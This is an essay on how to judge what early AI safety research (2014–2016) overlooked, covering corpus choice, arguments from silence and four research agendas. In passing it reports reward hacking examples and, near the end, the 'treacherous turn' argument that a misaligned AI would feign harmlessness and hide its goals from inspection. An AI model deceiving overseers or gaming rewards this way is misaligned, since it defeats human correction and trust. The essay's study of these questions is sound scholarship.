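# Choosing the sources when judging what early AI safety thought omitted

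## The period, its texts and the question of what was omitted

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. From 2014 to 2016 it was a small field, and a handful of institutes did most of the paid work. Its members produced a few formal agendas, which list research problems and ask others to work on them, and a much larger mass of books, forum posts, talks, letters and grant records. Later readers have used this material to judge which dangers the field overlooked, and their answers depend heavily on which parts they read.

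One possible omission is the risk that companies or states race to build advanced AI and skimp on precautions because none wants to come second. A first reader looks for this risk in the research agendas. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out six research topics. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) covers topics from labour markets to machines that modify themselves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five problems, and *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes eight. None of these agendas includes a race between developers among its problems, so the first reader concludes that early AI safety missed it.

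A second reader opens a longer document from the Future of Life Institute, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. Its chapter on forecasting discusses several AI projects advancing at the same time. The survey reports a proposal that this situation raises the risk of accidents "because no party wishes to lose the competition", and cites "Racing to the precipice", a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. It also gives the contrary view, that a balance of power might let rivals cooperate and monitor one another. The second reader concludes that the field knew about the problem before 2014.

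Both readers have reported their texts correctly. The survey is a list of research questions, addressed in part to "potential grantees", so the first reader would have included it under a looser definition of "agenda", and the dispute would have ended without any new evidence. Its compilers had also raised the same puzzle about an earlier generation, asking whether the first AI scientists thought about safety and, if so, "why was there so little published on the subject?"

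### Who worked on AI safety, and on what kind of AI

In 2014 two organisations did nearly all AI safety work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit founded in 2000, pursued mathematical research on how a highly capable machine should reason. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005, worked mainly on large strategic questions. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a review of budgets on an effective altruism website, the two spent $1.75 million between them that year. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, did less research of its own. It organised a conference and an open letter, and passed money on to others.

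Companies began hiring safety researchers later, and hired few. At the end of 2016, by the same review's estimate, DeepMind (the London company that Google had bought in January 2014) had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them new. The estimate for OpenAI and for Google Brain, Google's machine learning group, was between half a researcher and one and a half. MIRI, with seven research fellows, was still the largest technical group. University researchers entered the field mostly on FLI grants, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, opened a centre at Berkeley in August 2016.

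The review puts total spending at $3.3 million in 2015 and about $6.6 million in 2016, when more than fifty organisations had some explicit programme. These are rough figures. The reviewer assumed that every industry researcher cost $300,000 a year, so a person who moved from a non-profit to DeepMind raised the total sharply without adding anyone to the field.

The AI of the time was narrow, with each system built for its own kind of task. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues explained why the subject had become pressing by pointing to systems that wrote captions for images, played Atari games, beat a world champion at Go and learned a visual concept from a single example. Burden's (2023) history of the field, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, traces the surge in such results to 2012 and treats the large language models that came after this period as the first to approach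 general-purpose systems. Amodei and colleagues illustrated all five of their problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. A present-day reader, knowing that chatbots and a contest between a few large companies came next, is tempted to see omissions because the problems that turned out to matter now stand out from the many that looked equally likely then.

### The main texts and events

Most of the dates below come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. For three of them there are also notices from the time: for the first agenda, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014); for the letter, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER); and for Elon Musk's donation, a report by the campaign Stop Killer Robots. The survey is harder to date. The Future of Life Institute says it first went online on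 25 January 2016, but its appeal to potential grantees suggests that the compilers wrote at least part of it for the 2015 grant call.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July–September 2014 | Bostrom published *Superintelligence* |
| 4 November 2014 | MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum |
| 23 December 2014 | MIRI released its first technical agenda |
| 2–5 January 2015 | FLI held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico |
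| 11 January 2015 | CSER announced the open letter on robust and beneficial AI |
| 15 January 2015 | Musk announced $10 million for research grants through FLI |
| 1 July 2015 | FLI announced its first round of grants |
| August 2015 | The funder Open Philanthropy published a report on AI risk and added $1.2 million to FLI's grants; the EA Global conference held a panel on the subject |
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI announced itself to the public |
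| 25 January 2016 | FLI put its survey of research questions online |
| 21 June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared |
| Mid-2016 or later | MIRI released a second agenda, on machine learning |
| August 2016 | The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley |

The kinds of source behind these entries differ a good deal in length, purpose and audience.

- Agendas are short. Their authors picked a few problems out of many and argued that work on them could start at once.
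- *Superintelligence* is a book-length argument about machines that far exceed human ability. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, the Open Philanthropy report of August 2015, recommended it as the most detailed case for one particular risk.
- Forums and blogs hold objections and unfinished ideas. In a discussion on the website LessWrong, *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a commenter warned that an agenda without any monitoring of, or part in, the development of AI capabilities might need revision.
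- Talks reach a later reader only if somebody kept them. MIRI posted Jessica Taylor's 2016 conference talk both as a recording and as text, under the title *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*.
- Open letters carry many names and little detail. CSER counted over 70 signatories on the first day, and Russell and colleagues later gave a figure above 8,000.
- Grant records show what somebody chose to pay for. Future of Life Institute's *2015 grant program* includes abstracts of the funded projects, and GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* explains that with $6 million available a number of promising proposals would have had to go without.
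- Fairness research deals with discrimination by machine learning systems, for example in hiring. Amodei and colleagues supported it but set it outside their own subject, and whether it belongs to AI safety at all is a matter of dispute.

### Corpus, inclusion rule, omission and blind spot

A *corpus* is the set of documents that a judgement about past thought is based on. An *inclusion rule* is the test, stated or unstated, for whether a document belongs in the corpus. The first reader used a corpus of four agendas and did not state the inclusion rule.

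Citing a text by its title can leave a corpus unclear, because three texts are called *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The first is the Future of Life Institute's open letter, a brief statement that leaves the particulars to an attachment. The second is that attachment (2015), last revised on 23 January, twelve days after CSER's notice of the letter. The third is the article by Russell and colleagues that *AI Magazine* printed later in 2015. A critic who finds something missing from "Research Priorities" needs to say which text they mean.

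The 2017 funding review counted organisations "explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence", along with projects that people in the field identified as AI safety. This rule excluded anyone who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons, and anyone in near-term AI policy. One purpose of the review was to see where the community "might have blind spots", but the rule itself explains why little near-term policy work appears in the totals, so they can't show a blind spot there. The reviewer guards against this misreading by listing the exclusions. Timelines Wiki has a looser test for the years since 2000, for which its compilers included "relatively notable commentary", and this leaves a lot to their judgement.

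An *omission* is a problem that receives less than a stated level of coverage in a stated corpus. A *blind spot* is an omission that someone attributes to a whole field. Both definitions need a scale of coverage, and five levels are enough for most purposes. The race between AI developers can illustrate all five.

1. *Absent*: the source contains nothing on the problem. Russell and colleagues discuss accidental wars between autonomous weapons and cyberattacks between states, but never a race to build AI.
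2. *Mentioned*: the problem appears, and the author moves on. Soares and Fallenstein have one sentence on teams with incentives "to cut corners or take risks", with a reference to Bostrom's book. The first reader, looking only at the lists of topics, would have passed over it.
3. *Argued*: the source gives reasons for or against taking the problem seriously. FLI's survey just reaches this level, with a reason on each side and some follow-up questions about what such scenarios would lead to.
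4. *Prioritised*: somebody puts the problem ahead of others when handing out money, time or space. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) has the news that Bostrom received $1.5 million of Musk's donation for a new centre on "the geopolitical challenges posed by powerful AI". MIRI's own direct share was $300,000. Geopolitics is a wider heading than developer races, so the example is imperfect.
5. *Worked on*: somebody does research on the problem and produces a result. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did so in 2013 when they built a model of the race.

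Problems do not always pass through the levels in order. If the 2015 dating is right, a model of the race existed two years before the survey's compilers were asking grant applicants about it in general terms. Funding can also come well before the research. The funding review assumes that none of the grant money FLI awarded in 2015 was spent that year and that 37 per cent was spent in 2016, so research on a problem FLI prioritised in 2015 may not appear until after the period ends.

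The scale makes the opening dispute easier to state. In the corpus of four agendas, the race between developers is "mentioned" but not "argued", so it is an omission at the "argued" level. If the corpus also includes the survey, the race is not an omission at either level.

### A document, an organisation, a field

Critics often conflate three claims of very different scope. The narrowest is that one article, by Russell and colleagues, left out developer races. This is true, and anyone can check it in an hour.

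The Future of Life Institute did not ignore developer races. Its own survey covers them, and the survey's compilers thank the article's three authors for their work. The article's omission of races therefore can't be attributed to the Institute, even though its president, Max Tegmark, co-wrote the article and the Institute based its open letter on an earlier version. Claims about MIRI need similar care. Its first agenda was confined to technical topics, but Luke Muehlhauser, its former executive director, gave the survey's compilers a list of possible strategic projects. The acknowledgement does not specify whether races were on that list.

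Some documents do not state an organisation's position. *Concrete Problems* has six authors, of whom three worked at Google Brain and the others gave Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI as their affiliations. A gap in the paper is therefore weak evidence about what any of the four institutions thought.

The broadest claim is that the AI safety field had a blind spot for developer races in 2014–2016. To support it, a critic must decide who was in the field and find a corpus that covers all of them. The output of MIRI and FHI might come close for 2014, but it would not for 2016, when there were more than fifty organisations and the border with fairness and policy research was unsettled. How easy the claim is to refute also depends on whether the critic says that nobody mentioned races or that nobody worked on them. A single sentence in Soares and Fallenstein refutes the first version, but only a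 piece of research, such as the 2013 model, can refute the second.

The second reader can overreach here too. One model by three people and a paragraph in a survey show that the idea was in circulation, but we can't infer much from them about how many researchers took it seriously or how much time they spent on it.

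## What a document's silence can and cannot show

To argue from silence is to infer that something did not happen, or that nobody thought of it, because the surviving sources do not mention it. The reader argued this way in concluding that early AI safety had missed developer races because they were not among the problems in four research agendas. Historians of the ancient world often have to reason this way because so little writing from their period survives, and they have worked out in some detail when it is safe.

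### When historians accept the argument

John Lange's 1966 paper "The Argument from Silence" drew conditions from manuals of historical method for arguing that an event did not happen because a document does not mention it. In the summary Duncan (2012) gives in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, the document must survive, its author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and the event must be one the author could not have overlooked. Lange held that even then silence only suggests a conclusion, and that historians must judge each case separately.

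The agendas of 2014–2016 do not meet these conditions, since their authors never set out to list every danger they knew of.

Even a source that looks complete can have gaps. The medieval annals of Bergen, Norway, record several fires but omit one from about 1225–30, traces of which archaeologists later found. *8 Examples of the Weaknesses of the Argument from Silence* (2022), a post on a Christian apologetics blog, collects this and similar cases to argue that arguments from silence are weak. The post includes only cases in which silence misled, so it cannot show how often silence misleads.

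Brooks (2017) argues in *Arguments From Silence* that "nonexistence is the correct inference to draw from silence", provided the historian has first considered other reasons something might be left out of a text. If an idea did not exist at some time and place, silence is the only trace its absence could leave. A historian who rejected every argument from silence could therefore never show that a field had a blind spot.

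Duncan's main example is the Sherlock Holmes story in which nobody hears a dog bark on the night a horse disappears, and Holmes infers that the dog knew the thief. The inference depends on how likely the dog was to bark at a stranger, and how likely somebody was to hear the bark and report it. Duncan points out that Holmes never checks whether the dog was asleep or drugged.

### The recording probability

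Lange wanted a historian and a probability logician to work out guidelines together. Timothy McGrew supplied a method in a 2014 paper with the same title as Lange's, and Milstead explains it in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. McGrew asks how likely the author was to notice the event, how likely the author was to record it after noticing it, and how likely the record was to survive and reach present-day historians. Multiplying these three probabilities gives the *recording probability*, *r*. In the history of ideas, *r* is the chance that a problem someone had considered would appear in a given corpus.

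The rule for updating on silence follows in a few steps. Start with the odds that people in the field had considered the problem. If they had, the corpus is silent with probability 1 − *r*. If they had not, it is silent with probability 1, leaving stray mentions aside for now. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these two numbers:

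odds after silence = odds before × (1 − *r*)

Suppose a reader starts with even odds that somebody had considered the problem. If *r* is 0.2, silence lowers the odds to 0.8 to 1 and the probability from 50% to 44% (0.8/1.8), so the reader learns very little. If *r* is 0.9, the odds fall to 0.1 to 1 and the probability to 9%.

If we are only moderately confident in each of McGrew's steps, a document's silence is weak evidence that an event did not happen. Milstead reports that silence raises the chance that it did not happen from 50% to 79% if all three probabilities are 0.9, but to less than 60% if each is 0.67.

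The starting odds matter too. A reader who was already 90% sure that the field had considered a problem (odds of 9 to 1) would still be 47% sure after a silence with *r* = 0.9. The 2013 model shows that somebody had considered developer races, so silence in other documents cannot make that doubtful.

*r* also depends on the level of coverage. Someone who has considered a problem is more likely to mention it than to argue about it at length, so *r* is lower for "argued" than for "mentioned". Finding no argument about a problem in a corpus is therefore weaker evidence that nobody had considered it than finding no mention of it.

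### Several silent sources

Silence from several writers should count for more than silence from one. Secular Frontier's *The Argument from Silence, Part 2*, which discusses the ancient evidence about Jesus's empty tomb, argues that one writer might leave an event out, but it would be a strange coincidence if every writer did. This reasoning assumes that each writer decided independently what to leave out.

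If three sources each have *r* = 0.5 and are independent, the chance that all three omit a problem someone had considered is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. Their silence changes even odds that somebody had considered it to 0.125 to 1, an 11% chance. If two of the sources copy the third, the chance is 33%, the same as for a single source, because only one decision was made about what to include. Sources with some authors in common fall in between. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the three writers chose the contents together and a 50% chance that they chose separately, the chance that somebody had considered the problem is 24%.

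The three texts titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* grew out of one another, so a critic who finds a topic missing from all three has evidence from roughly one source.

People who never met can also be silent for the same reason. If several groups all wrote for machine learning researchers and left out politics to keep that audience, their silences on a political problem are not independent. The same difficulty arises in estimating the number of killings from overlapping lists of victims. HRDAG (2015) explains that the standard method assumes a victim on one list is no more likely than other victims to be on another.

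Relying on a later history adds another set of steps. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius never reports that he did. Milstead, following an objection by J. B. Lightfoot, points out that both men would have had to notice the fact and record it, and both records would have had to survive. The argument therefore multiplies six probabilities. If each is 0.95, it is about as strong as an argument with three steps at 0.9. If each is 0.6, the silence barely changes a 50% estimate. Concluding from Timelines Wiki that nobody raised a problem in 2015 requires this longer kind of argument, because somebody would have had to write the problem down and the compilers would then have had to find it notable.

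### Passing mentions in a large corpus

Adding sources until one of them mentions the problem leads to the opposite error. Suppose a forum has 3,000 posts and each has a 0.1% chance of mentioning some problem in passing. The chance that none of them mentions it is 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5%. The forum therefore has about a 95% chance of containing at least one mention, and "nobody thought of it" is almost certainly false.

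In *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, Gwern quotes the law of truly large numbers. If a coincidence happens to one person in a million each day, a country of 250 million people will have about 250 such coincidences a day.

| Posts in the corpus | Chance of at least one mention | Expected number of mentions | Expected share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 26% | 0.3 | 0.1% |
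| 3,000 | 95% | 3 | 0.1% |

The calculation treats posts as independent, but people in a discussion pick up one another's topics. If the 3,000 posts form 300 threads of ten, and either all ten posts in a thread mention the problem or none do, the chance of finding a mention falls to 26%, although the expected number of mentions is still three. Even so, a large enough forum will contain a remark on nearly any topic.

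A small change to the rule shows how weak such a remark is as evidence. If "considered" now means that somebody gave the problem serious thought, and *q* is the chance that the corpus contains a mention even though nobody did, then finding a mention multiplies the odds that the problem was considered by *r*/*q*, and finding none multiplies them by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*). In the forum of 3,000 posts, *q* is 0.95. If *r* is 0.99, a mention raises a reader's estimate from 50% to just 51%. Silence would lower it from 50% to 17%, but a forum of that size almost always contains a mention.

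In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, Skinner (1969) warned historians of political thought against treating an author's scattered remarks as a doctrine on a subject that later readers expect the author to have covered. People make much the same mistake when they answer a critic of early AI safety by finding one comment on an old forum and announcing that the field "knew".

### Attention share and the choice of corpus

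The last column of the table gives the *attention share*, the fraction of a corpus, or of money or working time, that goes to a problem. It does not change as the corpus grows. Presence, by contrast, is whether anybody raised the problem at all. A critic who says that a field neglected a risk is making a claim about attention share. Three mentions in 3,000 posts support the claim of neglect, although they refute the claim that nobody thought of the risk.

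A small set of documents gives a poor estimate of a problem's share of attention. If a problem appears in none of *n* documents drawn at random, a reader can rule out, with 95% confidence, only that it appears in more than roughly 3/*n* of all documents. That limit is 0.1% for 3,000 documents and nearly 10% for 30. For four documents, the exact limit is 53%. The four agendas were not a random draw from everything the field wrote, but even if they had been, a problem absent from all four could still have appeared in half of the field's documents.

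The answer also depends on what one counts. Developer races got a single sentence in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, but Bostrom's centre, whose wider brief included geopolitics, was to receive 15% of Musk's donation. A low share is not necessarily a mistake, since researchers may have had good reasons to think a problem was unlikely or that it was too early to work on it.

Small corpora tend to overstate omission and large ones to understate it, so the choice of corpus can decide the verdict before anyone reads the documents. Political scientists who use history as data have the same problem. In *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, Lustick (1996) argued that they are drawn to historical accounts that already fit the theory they want to test, because those accounts seem the most convincing. The theory then passes its test even though no one meant to bias the result.

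Møller and Skaaning (2021), in *The Ulysses Principle*, distinguish this confirmation bias from convenience sampling, which means using the sources that are easiest to reach. Both are tempting here because the agendas are short and a forum search can turn up a stray comment in seconds.

They propose adopting rules for choosing sources and then keeping to them, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. Jørgen Møller's own list of rules, in Broadstreet's *The Problem of History Revisited*, includes giving page references for every factual claim, which would help in any dispute over who mentioned what. Another rule, to prefer recent historical work to old, suits the secondary literature it was meant for but not the documents of 2014–2016, which are evidence because of their age. Møller also admits that he finds the rules hard to follow, and says that most people who cite Lustick do little more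 than acknowledge the problem.

### How one could estimate r

Duncan objects to the whole approach because Bayes's theorem cannot produce a probability unless somebody first supplies other probabilities. On this view, an argument from silence depends on an expert's judgement and on the audience's trust in that expert. Lange had a similar worry, since a historical event may be the only one of its kind, leaving no frequencies to count.

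Milstead proposes using a range, from the lowest probability anyone could reasonably grant to the highest. This often settles more than one might expect. If the critic puts *r* for the agendas at 0.5 and the defender puts it at 0.2, even odds fall to 33% and 44% respectively, and the silence shows little in either case. If the range runs from 0.2 to 0.9, the result could be anywhere from 44% down to 9%, and the parties need a better estimate before they can argue about the conclusion.

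A researcher could estimate *r* better by testing the corpus on known cases. They could list twenty problems that other records show people in the field had considered by 2015, and count how many appear in the corpus. If five do, *r* is about 0.25. This estimate is probably too high, because every problem on the list was recorded somewhere, and problems recorded in one place are more likely to be recorded in another. It is also an average, and *r* may differ greatly between technical puzzles and political dangers.

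Hindsight distorts both the list and the guesses. *Hindsight bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment by Fischhoff and Beyth in which students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Four of the five groups were first told which outcome had occurred, and each of the four was told a different one. People who know an outcome greatly overrate how predictable it was. Likewise, a reader who knows that a risk later became important will feel that any competent author must have written about it, and will set *r* too high.

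Hindsight can also make us set *r* too low, because once we know that a text omits something, we easily find reasons why it had to. Eusebius wrote a life of the emperor Constantine without mentioning the killing of Constantine's wife and son. McGrew, as quoted in *8 Examples of the Weaknesses of the Argument from Silence*, can think of a motive for leaving it out, but adds that a reader who did not know of the omission would have opened the book curious to see how Eusebius handled the killings.

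*Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes retrodiction as a check on both tendencies. Historians write down what they expect unopened records to contain and how confident they are in each prediction, then compare the predictions with the records once these become available. A historian of AI safety could do this with a forum archive they had not yet read, assigning an *r* to each of twenty problems, including several that never came to anything, before searching the archive. Gill and colleagues concede that the method is useless where no new evidence will turn up, so it works better for forums than for conversations nobody wrote down.

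Brooks also regards an absence as stronger evidence when it ends abruptly. If a problem is missing from a forum through 2016 and common there from 2017, the later posts show that people on that forum wrote about it once they had it in mind, which suggests a high *r* for the earlier years. The inference is weaker if many new people joined around that time.

### Where the model fails

The formula uses the same *r* however seriously people took a problem, which is wrong if they kept serious problems secret. Brooks notes that people may leave something out because only an inner circle knows of it or because mentioning it is politically dangerous. A researcher who feared that describing a danger would help somebody cause it also had a reason to keep quiet, and that reason was stronger for greater dangers. For such problems *r* is close to zero, so silence leaves the odds almost unchanged.

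Silence can even raise the odds that people thought seriously about a danger. Suppose people who haven't done so still mention the danger casually with probability 0.3, while those who have are careful and mention it with probability 0.1. Finding no mention then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, so a reader who started at 50% should move to 56%.

Other motives work in the opposite direction. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* describes sources who want their audience to believe something but also need to be accurate. When they say nothing, a listener may infer that they do not believe what they wanted to say. If a company would have gained by announcing a plan for some risk but announced none, it probably had no plan. Reading a silence correctly therefore requires knowing what the author stood to gain by speaking.

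Problems that everyone took for granted are even harder to judge, since people may leave them out precisely because they are widely known. If researchers in 2015 all assumed that companies would compete, an author writing for colleagues had no need to say so. A reader who applied *r* = 0.9 from ordinary cases would conclude that there was a 9% chance anybody had considered competition. Shared assumptions do sometimes leave traces in what authors build on them. In their sentence on cutting corners, for instance, Soares and Fallenstein take the incentives to do so for granted. Someone who searched only for the phrase "arms race" could easily miss a sentence like that and mistake a difference in vocabulary for silence.

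Finally, the formula gives at most a probability that people did not consider a problem. Calling that omission a failure requires a further argument. Skinner held that we can say people failed to do something only if they intended, and could have intended, to try it. By that standard, authors who set out to list technical problems did not fail to list political ones. Whether they should have taken on a wider task is a question about their judgement, and the omissions in their agendas are not evidence either way.

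## The formal research agendas and their own selection rules

Each of the four formal agendas states what its authors wanted to include, and two also explain what they left out. Readers can use these statements to judge how likely an agenda was to include a given problem if its authors had thought about it.

### What the agendas list

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, as MIRI has since retitled its agenda of December 2014, take eleven pages before the references to describe six topics:

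- *Realistic world-models*: how a machine can learn about a world that it is itself part of, and find in its picture of that world the things its goals refer to.
- *Decision theory*: how it can work out what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact take.
- *Logical uncertainty*: how it should reason when it knows the rules of a system but has not had time to compute what follows from them.
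- *Vingean reflection*, after the writer Vernor Vinge: how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself, whose actions it cannot work out in advance.
- *Error tolerance*: how to build a machine that lets its programmers correct it or switch it off.
- *Value specification*: how a machine can learn what people want, given that nobody can write it all down.

MIRI changed the agenda's text as well as its title. The retitled version cites papers from 2015 and no longer includes the sentence about teams with incentives to cut corners. That sentence had put developer races at the "mentioned" level, and without it the agenda doesn't mention them.

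The research priorities attached to the open letter of January 2015 are far broader, although they take up only ten pages in the version Russell and colleagues published in *AI Magazine*. The short-term half covers economics (which jobs machines will take, and what policies might help), law and ethics (liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy) and computer science. The computer science part has four headings, which the long-term half also uses. *Verification* means proving that a system has the properties its designers specified. *Validity* means making sure that a system that meets its specification does not still behave badly. The article's example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. *Security* is protection against manipulation by outsiders, and *control* is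 people's ability to step in once a system is running.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, June 2016) sorts its five problems by where things went wrong. The designer may specify the wrong goal, so that the machine does damage nobody told it to avoid (*negative side effects*) or earns its reward by a trick (*reward hacking*). The designer may also know the right goal but find it impractical to check often enough (*scalable oversight*). Even with the right goal, a machine may do harm because it tries something dangerous while learning (*safe exploration*) or because it meets conditions unlike those it trained in (*distributional shift*).

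MIRI's second agenda followed in July 2016 and takes about twenty pages before the references. MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced it, sorts the eight problems into two groups. Three of them would make a system safer by keeping people involved: getting it to notice when its training data do not settle a question, to imitate a human, and to act in ways that a human overseer can assess. The remaining five are meant for systems that act on their own:

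- goals about the world itself, as opposed to goals about sensor readings
- cautious concepts that exclude odd cases
- measures of a system's impact
- "mild" optimisation, which stops when a result is good enough
- removing a system's default incentives to deceive people or compete with them for resources

MIRI illustrates the two approaches with a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty. A robot that can recognise ambiguity would ask whether cats are food, while one with cautious concepts would assume they are not.

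### How the authors chose

Soares and Fallenstein wrote that they "primarily" covered topics that pass four tests. A *tractable* topic is concrete enough for progress today. An *uncrowded* topic has few people working on it and would probably not be solved by ordinary AI research. A *focused* topic helps people build systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals, rather than capable systems in general. The last test excludes topics that people could safely leave to later AI systems. An advanced machine could help improve computer vision, but programmers could not safely rely on a machine with reasons to deceive them to work out how to prevent such deception.

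They did not apply the tests strictly. They admitted that decision theory and logical uncertainty can look like general AI theory, and that a more intuitive list might emphasize constraining AI or teaching it values more. They were also unsure whether anyone could fully solve the problems they had called tractable.

Russell and colleagues had the loosest selection rule. They wanted research that would help "maximize the societal benefit of AI", and they said twice that their examples were not exhaustive. To justify the long-term half, they required only a non-negligible chance that AI would surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and they compared the research to insuring a house against fire. This breadth probably helped the letter attract people with very different concerns. According to CSER, the first signatories included all three founders of DeepMind and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky.

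Amodei and colleagues covered only accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. Within that class they looked for problems "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems of the time. Much of the public debate was about superintelligence with the wrong goal, and they stayed close to existing technology because they thought such scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

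Taylor and colleagues required solutions to work for systems far more capable than any that existed in 2016, so a solution could not depend on a machine not knowing a fact it might discover or failing to think of some strategy. They called their list incomplete and devoted more of it to new research directions than to areas with programmes already under way.

According to MIRI, its 2014 agenda started with the least understood long-term problems, while *Concrete Problems*, by Amodei and colleagues, started with those most applicable to present systems. But Amodei and colleagues described their work as useful against short-term risks too.

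All four groups wanted research that could begin at once. Even the open letter on the Future of Life Institute's website ends by pointing to "concrete research directions that can be pursued today". A danger that nobody yet knew how to study was therefore unlikely to appear in any of the agendas, however seriously their authors took it.

### What the rules do to the value of silence

An agenda's recording probability, *r*, depends on whether a problem passes its selection rule. *r* may be fairly high for a problem that passes, but for one that fails it is close to zero in the list of topics, so the problem's absence from the list is almost no evidence about whether the authors had considered it.

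MIRI's 2014 agenda does not include program verification among its six topics, although Soares and Fallenstein call it "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs. They left it out because an active community was already studying it. Under such a rule, a problem's absence from the list can even suggest that it was getting plenty of attention. Suppose they would list a problem with probability 0.1 if many people were working on it and 0.5 if hardly anyone was. When they do not list it, the odds that many people were working on it rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so a reader who started at 50% should move to 64%.

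Some problems that failed the tests are still mentioned in the text, but a search of the headings would miss them. Soares and Fallenstein warn that total control over a superintelligent system would give a few people unprecedented power, and then "largely leave the philosophical questions aside". A footnote adds that they would not want to benefit humans at the expense of sentient animals, or of sentient machines if anyone builds them.

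*Concrete Problems* excludes deliberate misuse by definition, because intended harm is not an accident. Its eighth section, on related efforts, still lists six neighbouring subjects: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Amodei and colleagues wrote that research on these subjects had "both urgency and great promise". The entry on abuse is a single question about how to prevent people from using machine learning to attack or harm others, and it has one reference, while fairness and security have six each. So misuse is "mentioned" in the paper and not "argued". A critic can fairly object to how little space it got, but cannot say that Amodei and colleagues overlooked it.

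The paper's eighth section has a looser selection rule than the rest. It briefly lists emerging themes in research on AI's social effects, so a subject that already had a literature had a reasonable chance of being included. The list omits developer races, which is slightly better evidence that the authors did not have races in mind than the absence of races from the five accident problems, but the list is too short for the omission to count for much.

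An agenda's omission of a problem should be most informative when the problem passes the agenda's own selection rule. Reading an AI system's goals from the outside passes at least two of MIRI's tests, because it would help with alignment in particular and nobody could safely leave it to a machine that might be deceptive. The 2014 agenda does not include it, but Luke Muehlhauser, who once led MIRI, had already written about at least a closely related problem in an August 2013 post on transparency in safety-critical systems, which the Future of Life Institute's survey cites. The omission therefore doesn't show that nobody at MIRI had considered transparency. Soares and Fallenstein may have judged the problem intractable or had other reasons for leaving it out.

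A judgement that an author states outright is better evidence of a mistake than anything the author leaves out. Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems which only give people recommendations, such as speech systems, "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm" compared with systems that control things directly, such as industrial machinery. Someone who thinks that early researchers underrated the dangers of chatbots can quote this sentence instead of relying on an omission. Quoting it alone would be a little unfair, because the same paper gives an example of a language model that produces offensive text and rates it, with high confidence, as unproblematic.

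Later comparisons of the agendas can also mislead if they do not state a level of coverage. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reviews earlier agendas and describes MIRI's 2014 research directions as not directly addressing AI systems that serve several stakeholders, and as not addressing the modelling of human cognition. The point about stakeholders holds at the "argued" level, since Soares and Fallenstein say only that designers should build machines to act in the common interest as well as in their operators' interest. The point about cognition is harder to accept, because one of the technical problems in MIRI's agenda is how a system could model its operator well enough to extract the operator's preferences from the model. *ARCHES* may be referring to a fuller science of how people think, but then the omission is much narrower than it sounds.

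The four agendas are not independent sources. Paul Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and, according to Taylor and colleagues, also supplied many of the initial ideas for MIRI's second agenda. Russell and colleagues cite MIRI's first agenda. All four also required work that could start immediately, which led them to exclude the same sorts of problems.

The agendas are much stronger evidence about priorities than about awareness. A group that asks others to work on eight problems has put those eight ahead of the rest, so a problem on none of the lists was not a priority for any of the four groups when they wrote them. The selection rules are still open to question, because if every group picks problems it can start on today, a problem that needs years of groundwork may never get it.

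### The short priorities document and the long survey

The Future of Life Institute's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* came out of the same effort as the short priorities document. It has 34 pages, 27 of them before the references. The compilers copied much of the short document word for word, drew on MIRI's agenda and on lists from several other people, and added long series of numbered questions and new chapters on forecasting and policy. They aimed for topics that would be "most useful to do now" and expected to find that "some important ones are missing".

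The longer and shorter texts both include a warning that automation may make incomes more unequal, and that the disparity may fall disproportionately along lines of race, class and gender. This warning is about who loses work and income. Neither text covers biased decisions by machine learning systems, the subject of the fairness research whose place in AI safety is in dispute.

The survey contains an argument about deception that the short document lacks. A superintelligent system with goals unlike ours would know that people will use it only once they trust it, so it would have a reason to look harmless until then, and it may already have disguised itself by the time anyone inspects it. The compilers concluded that people would need enough insight into the system's thinking to catch the "treacherous turn", by which they meant the moment it first thinks of deceiving them. In two places they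 asked how easily people could read the beliefs and goals of different kinds of AI system from the outside.

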